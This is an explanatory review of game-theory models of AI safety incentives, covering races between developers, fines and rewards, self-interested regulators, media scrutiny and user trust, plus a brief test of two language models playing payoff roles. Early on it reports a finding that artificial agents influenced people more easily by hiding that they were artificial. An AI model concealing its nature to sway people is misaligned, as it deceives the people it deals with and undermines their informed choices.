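Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, tried to promote fairness another way, by adding artificial agents to a simulated population of 100 people playing the ultimatum game. These agents are more likely to accept generous offers and try to offer each person the least that person will accept, so people who demand more receive more.

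The population can become fair, remain selfish, or end up with people who make fair offers to artificial agents but refuse each other's offers. Cimpeanu and Stewart call the third outcome "unintended consequences". It disappears if the artificial agents set their standard at an even split.

For this to work, the artificial agents must distinguish sharply between good and bad offers. If they take part in a tenth of interactions, a person who offers more loses money in the other nine-tenths and must make it back in interactions with the agents. By the paper's formula, if the agents accept half of all 25% offers, their acceptance rate must rise from 10% to 90% as the offer increases by about nine percentage points.

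It was best for artificial agents to reveal what they were whenever people who knew they were dealing with one both offered more and demanded more. In a repeated cooperation game, however, agents could generally influence people more easily by hiding that they were artificial.

### Rewards and fines in the AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), which Cimpeanu did not coauthor, added incentives to the early regime of the AI race. Rivals, rather than a state, impose these incentives by changing a developer's speed. A punisher always develops safely and slows down a rival that has just skipped precautions, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder also develops safely and speeds up safe rivals by sharing staff or knowledge. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

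The early example from the first section, with a disaster probability of 0.5, shows why a slowdown works. Without punishment, a safe developer's payoffs against the two kinds of rival sum to 52.8 and an unsafe developer's to 113.85, so unsafe play spreads. If punishment stops both the unsafe developer and the punisher, the punisher gets −1 against an unsafe rival, which gets 0. The punisher's sum is then 50 and the unsafe developer's is 38.25, so developers tend to copy the punisher. Punishment this strong gives punishers the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, even though it hurts them too.

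Punishment does not eliminate unsafe play. When everyone is safe, developers who never punish earn as much as punishers, so they can gradually replace the punishers, and unsafe developers can then return. Han and colleagues modelled incentives that slow the giver by one unit of speed and change the rival's speed by one unit. At a disaster probability of 0.75, they found that 34% of play was unsafe with punishment and 90% with rewards.

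Rewards have a similar weakness, since safe developers who accept help without giving any always do better than rewarders. They also need to be efficient. A rewarder has the advantage over an unsafe developer only if

p_r > 1 − (1 + gain in the rival's speed − loss in the rewarder's speed) / (3s).

If the gain equals the loss, the boundary is the same as before, 0.78 at s = 1.5. If the gain is 3 and the loss 1.5, it falls to 0.44. With those values and a disaster probability of 0.75, 16% of play was unsafe under rewards and 26% under punishment. When the researchers raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, making copying more sensitive to earnings, unsafe play fell to 0% under rewards but rose to 72% under punishment. But a gain of 3 makes a safe developer four times as fast, and it is hard to see how one AI company could speed up another that much.

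Results from other games are mixed on whether rewards or fines are better. Chen and Perc cite findings that institutional punishment achieves a given level of cooperation at lower cost. But in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) found that rewards were consistently better than punishment at helping agents coordinate on new technology. Results were best when the institution divided its budget well between getting agents to sign an agreement and getting them to keep it.

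### When does a fine over-regulate?

Punishment can also suppress unsafe development when unsafe development benefits developers collectively. At a disaster probability of 0.25, two unsafe developers in the early example earn 57.4 each, while two safe ones earn 51 each. If a punisher reduces its own speed from 1 to 0.7 to slow an unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the prize. Punishers take over, and average earnings fall by about 11%. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards did not cause it in their simulations, so they recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and fines when the risk is clearly high.

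That recommendation is based only on developers' earnings. If a disaster also does harm to the public worth nine times an outright win, safety is collectively better at any risk above 0.03, and the fine is no longer excessive at a risk of 0.25. When the possible harm is that large, uncertainty is a reason to prefer the stronger instrument.

A monetary fine can be smaller and more precise than a slowdown. The 2021 model does not include fines, but they are easy to add to the early example. To make copying favour safety at a disaster probability of 0.5, a regulator would have to charge unsafe developers about 31 per round, which adds up to a fifth of the prize over their 67-round race. At about 50 per round, or a third of the prize in total, copying would favour safety throughout the dilemma zone. Only a larger fine would over-regulate by the researchers' definition. This assumes the regulator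 catches every unsafe developer and can collect the money even after a disaster.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise. At low risk, developers stay out of the agreement and take risks without punishment. At medium risk, signatories develop safely with each other but drop precautions against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing brings no advantage. The scheme reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone without suppressing it at low risk, whether rivals or an institution imposed the punishment. Letting signatories drop precautions would be a poor safeguard against a disaster that harms the public, but the researchers report similar safety outcomes when signatories stay safe even against those who refuse.

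### What has not been tested in a race

None of these race models tests the cost-saving rules from the fairness studies. The network study gave a large fixed subsidy to some safe hubs, but it did not compare payments based on the population or the neighbourhood, or stop paying once safety had spread. In the voluntary commitments paper, Han and colleagues leave for future work the question of how an institution could minimise its costs. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists institutional incentives among what models of AI development neglect.

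The finding about demanding responders has no direct equivalent in the race either, because developers do not accept or reject offers. The closest match might be companies that refuse to work with unsafe developers. It is also unclear how strict the criteria should be. Looser criteria helped on lattices when agents often experimented, and Fernández Domingos and Han found that a model with frequent experimentation and weak sensitivity to earnings best fitted their participants' behaviour.

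Rewards would probably have to be large. In the early example, a safe developer whose only rival is unsafe earns 1.8 per round while the rival earns 75.6. The safe developer would need a reward of 73.8, nearly three-quarters of the prize per round, to match its rival.

Weak interventions can also backfire in models where players don't imitate each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A minimum safety standard for the second company can make the final product less safe, because the first invests less in safety and leaves the second to make up the difference. This happens only if the standard is no higher than the level of safety the companies would reach without it. A rule that applies only to the first company never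 has this effect.

The backfiring seen in the cooperation game could also occur in a race. An unsafe developer earns 37.35 more per round from a safe rival than from an unsafe one, so a small subsidy that keeps safe developers in business also benefits their unsafe rivals. But unsafe developers still earn 38.25 from each other, whereas defectors in the cooperation game earn nothing, so the collapse that lets cooperators recover in that game might never happen in a race.

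## Can users, regulators and the media make developers build safe AI?

The incentives discussed so far depend on an outside body that always does its job. A real regulator has a budget and interests of its own, and users can refuse products they distrust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that Cimpeanu coauthored, includes the choices of both groups in its model. Each game has one player from each of three populations, users, developers and regulators, and agents copy members of their own population who earn more. The developers only choose whether to pay for safety and do not race each other.

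| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | user's benefit from safe AI | 4 |
| ε | share of that benefit the user gets from unsafe AI (negative if it harms the user) | varies |
| b_P | developer's revenue when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | developer's cost of safety | 0.5 |
| u | fine for an unsafe developer | 1.5 |
| b_R | regulator's funding when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | regulator's cost of enforcement | 0.5 or 5 |
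| v | regulator's extra cost of punishing someone | 0.5 |

If the user does not adopt the AI system, the developer earns no revenue and the regulator receives no funding, but both still pay for any safety work or enforcement they have chosen. Alalawi and colleagues treat regulators as self-interested partly because governments sometimes leave enforcement to private audit firms.

### Why would a regulator enforce the rules?

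In the basic model, regulators have no reason to enforce safety rules, because they are funded whenever a user adopts AI and enforcement only adds costs. A bigger fine for developers doesn't help, since it doesn't change the regulator's payoff. So regulators stop enforcing the rules and developers stop taking precautions. Users still adopt AI if an unsafe system is better for them than none (ε above zero), but otherwise they don't.

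A government could reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In the preprint's example, this reward is 1.5 more than the cost of punishing. If everyone adopts, a regulator gains 1.5 times the share of unsafe developers by enforcing, minus 0.5, so enforcement pays only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Safety pays for developers only while more than a third of regulators enforce, because the fine is three times the cost of precautions. This produces a cycle:

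1. Many developers are unsafe, so regulators can earn rewards by enforcing.
2. Enforcement spreads, and developers become safe to avoid fines.
3. Regulators have few developers left to catch, so they save money by not enforcing.
4. Developers drop their precautions, and the cycle restarts.

The preprint's equations imply that, averaged over a full cycle, two-thirds of developers are safe and a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine would leave average safety unchanged and halve average enforcement to a sixth, because fewer inspections would be enough to deter developers. Raising the regulators' reward so that it exceeds the cost of punishing by 5 instead of 1.5 would increase the average share of safe developers to 90%. If the fine is smaller than the cost of precautions, developers pay it and stay unsafe while regulators keep collecting rewards.

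For the case in which unsafe AI harms users, the preprint also lists full adoption, full compliance and no enforcement as a stable outcome. This is a mistake, because without enforcement a developer saves 0.5 by dropping precautions, so unsafe development spreads. The preprint's own stability formula also shows that the outcome is unstable, since stability requires every eigenvalue to be negative and one of them equals c_P, which is positive. In the abstract of the journal version, *Trust AI regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2025) say only that "some level" of safe development and trust evolves when governments reward regulators, which is compatible with a cycle.

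### Users who check the regulator

Alalawi and colleagues' second solution is conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its funding. If a share x of users follow this policy and a share y of developers are safe, enforcing earns the regulator more than not enforcing when

x × b_R + x(1 − y)(reward − v) > c_R.

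With full adoption and compliance, the reward no longer matters, and the regulator gains b_R − c_R by enforcing. This is 3.5 when enforcement costs 0.5, so the regulator keeps enforcing even though there are no unsafe developers to catch. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing, so it stops. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off than unconditional trust, because conditional users don't adopt unsafe AI even when it would benefit them slightly.

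Conditional trust also needs enough users to follow it initially, because regulators have no funding to gain if no one adopts AI. With an enforcement cost of 0.5 and fully compliant developers, regulators benefit from enforcing only once more than one user in eight follows the policy.

The model assumes that users know, at no cost, which regulators do their job. If lax regulators can sometimes pass as strict ones, conditional trust can withstand much more bad information when enforcement costs less. Enforcement at a cost of 0.5 is still worthwhile if lax regulators fool users up to 87% of the time, but at a cost of 2 it is worthwhile only if they fool users less than half the time.

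Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). If precautions cost a large developer 1% of turnover, even the maximum fine would deter it from skipping them only if it expected to be fined at least a third of the time, so the Commission also needs the budget to enforce the rules that often.

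### Should the media investigate developers or regulators?

Users rarely have the time or expertise to judge regulators themselves. Balabanova and colleagues added a fourth self-interested population to do this, the commentariat, made up of journalists, academics and other commentators. In their model, users either follow a commentator's advice or never adopt the AI.

Investigating lowers a commentator's payoff by c_I but ensures that the advice is right. Without investigating, a commentator gives wrong advice with probability p_w. (One passage in the paper defines p_w as the chance of being right, but the payoffs fit the chance of being wrong.) When a user follows the advice, the commentator gains b_I in reputation if it is right and loses c_w if it is wrong. The commentator's payoffs are as follows:

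| | User follows advice | User never adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | b_I − c_I | −c_I |
| Don't investigate | (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w × c_w | 0 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives p_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I with a follower and −c_I without one. Investigating therefore pays when

(share of users who follow advice) × p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

Suppose everyone follows advice, uninformed commentators are wrong half the time, and a mistake lowers their payoff by 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any reputational benefit is enough to make investigating worthwhile. If it costs 5, the benefit must be greater than 9, more than twice what a user gains from safe AI. In the simulations, when commentators had little reputation to gain or lose, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

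Balabanova and colleagues compared two versions of the model, one in which commentators investigate developers and one in which they investigate regulators.

| | Investigating developers | Investigating regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt if | the developer is safe | the regulator enforces |
| An unsafe developer loses | the sale, worth 4 | 1.5, if the regulator enforces |
| A lax regulator loses | nothing | its funding, worth 4 |
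| Besides investigation paying, safety needs | c_P < b_P | c_P < u and c_R < b_R |

Safety requires weaker conditions when commentators investigate developers. Users then refuse unsafe products, so enforcement adds nothing and regulators stop it. If everyone follows advice and uninformed commentators are wrong half the time, developers do better by being safe once more than one commentator in eight investigates. When commentators investigate regulators instead, the outcome is much like that of conditional trust, and safety fails in the same way when enforcement is too expensive.

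In this comparison, both kinds of investigation cost the same. In practice, a journalist may find it much easier to learn whether a regulator has carried out inspections than whether a complex AI system is safe. Investigating regulators could then be the better choice, provided enforcement is affordable.

The model also probably overstates how long good journalism would last. It assumes that commentators who don't investigate are just as likely to be wrong when every developer is safe. But in that case they could recommend every developer and always be right. Investigating would then bring no advantage, and unsafe developers could return, much as they do when governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers.

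### What two language models chose

Balabanova and colleagues also had two older language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, play the game. In each test, one model played all four roles separately. The prompt listed the payoffs for every combination of choices, and each player chose once between "Option A" and "Option B". The players could not copy others or learn from experience.

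As commentators, GPT-4o and Mistral Large usually investigated when the reputational benefit was high. When there was no benefit, they investigated more if the penalty for mistakes was larger, and GPT-4o investigated more often than Mistral Large. As developers, both were mostly safe when commentators investigated developers and less safe when commentators investigated regulators. As regulators, both mostly declined to enforce in either case, although Mistral Large enforced slightly more often when commentators investigated regulators.

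The lack of enforcement in that second version may be consistent with game theory, although Balabanova and colleagues regard it as a departure. In their published sample prompt, for the version where commentators investigate developers, enforcement costs the regulator 5 and adoption brings it only 4. If the tests in the second version used the same cost, refusing to enforce gave the regulator its highest payoff.

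These results show how two language models responded to a table of payoffs in a single round. They are weak evidence about how companies or officials behave, and newer models might choose differently.

### The media without a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), also coauthored by Cimpeanu, removes the regulator from the model. It gives several examples of companies responding to bad publicity. In 2024, Google adjusted an AI search feature after reports that it had suggested putting glue on pizza. That same year, after an investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it.

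In the model, users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow good media or follow bad media. Good media costs the user c_i and judges developers correctly with probability q. Bad media is free, but its advice is random. A developer earns b_c from each adoption, and safety costs the developer c_c.

Against users of good media, a safe developer earns q × b_c − c_c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b_c. Safety therefore pays when

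(2q − 1)b_c > c_c.

If a sale is worth 0.4, good media must be right more than 62.5% of the time when safety costs 0.1, and more than 75% when it costs 0.2. These figures assume that every user follows good media. If some don't, it has to be more accurate, because the other three kinds of user treat safe and unsafe developers alike.

The simulations had a similar pattern, in which good media had to be more accurate when safety or good media cost more. At 90% accuracy, cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25 or good media more than about 0.35. The second limit follows from the payoffs. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and good media recommends it 90% of the time, so a user who pays more than 0.36 for that advice loses out even if every developer is safe.

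Cooperation usually rose and fell in cycles. In one example, safety costs 0.2, good media costs 0.05 and is 90% accurate, and an unsafe product costs its user 0.8. Developers gain from being safe only while more than 62.5% of users follow good media. But once about 88% of developers are safe, users earn more by dropping good media and adopting every product. Unsafe developers then exploit them until good media is worth paying for again.

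The population can also collapse into a state with no adoption and no safety. In this example, if fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting nothing than by following good media. The population kept cycling when half of the developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when 45% were. With safety and good media each costing 0.1, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to collapse. Simulated populations of limited size could recover from collapse because agents sometimes tried other strategies at random.

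The researchers' main measure of success averages the share of developers who build safe AI and the share of users who adopt AI. A user who adopts an unsafe product also raises the score, so a high score doesn't always mean that people are well protected.

The model also assumes that only the user is harmed, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Users in the model therefore have no reason to refuse a product that helps them but harms other people. Good reporting might still lead voters or governments to act against such a product, but the model includes neither.

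### Is trusting AI the same as using it?

Most of these models treat using an AI system as trusting it. But an employer may require people to use a system they distrust, and people may use a system constantly while checking everything it produces. Members of the same research group, without Cimpeanu, make this criticism of their earlier work in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which defines trust as checking less often.

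In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. One kind of user checks the developer's conduct every round and stops adopting the AI after an unsafe round. A trusting user begins the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row checks only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, this more than halves the amount of checking. Another kind of user becomes distrustful after three unsafe rounds and then rarely checks whether the developer has improved. Other users always adopt or never adopt.

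When users always adopt, developers benefit from safety only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. When users check, losing future sales is usually enough to make safety the better choice. In the paper's example, a sale is worth 4 and safety costs 0.5. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from a user who checks, while an unsafe developer sells only once and averages at most 0.4.

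This works only if checking reduces users' payoffs very little. With a penalty of only 0.1, all developers became safe when the reduction was small. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When the reduction was 1, a quarter of the benefit of safe AI, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

In Bashir and colleagues' model, a penalty larger than the cost of safety makes safe development with universal adoption stable. But if unsafe AI harms users, unsafe development with no adoption is stable too, so the penalty alone may not move a population out of that state. The model applies the penalty automatically whenever someone adopts an unsafe product. This leaves out the problem Alalawi and colleagues identified, that a regulator may have no reason to impose a penalty.

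The models also omit developers who behave well until users stop watching. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026), which Cimpeanu coauthored, includes a similar strategy in general two-player games, where a player cooperates until its partner is likely to trust it and then defects. In these games, trust promoted cooperation most when the temptation to defect was large, even with such players in the population. Trust also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake, because a trusting partner checks less often and so misses some of the mistakes.

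The payoffs in *Trust or Check?* suggest that occasional checks could also deter this kind of developer. If the user has a 25% chance of checking in each round, a developer that stops taking precautions after three safe rounds makes about 3.5 sales on average after that, before the user leaves or the ten rounds end. It earns about 24 in total, while a developer that stays safe earns 35. Turning unsafe after three rounds would pay only if safety cost more than about half the developer's revenue.
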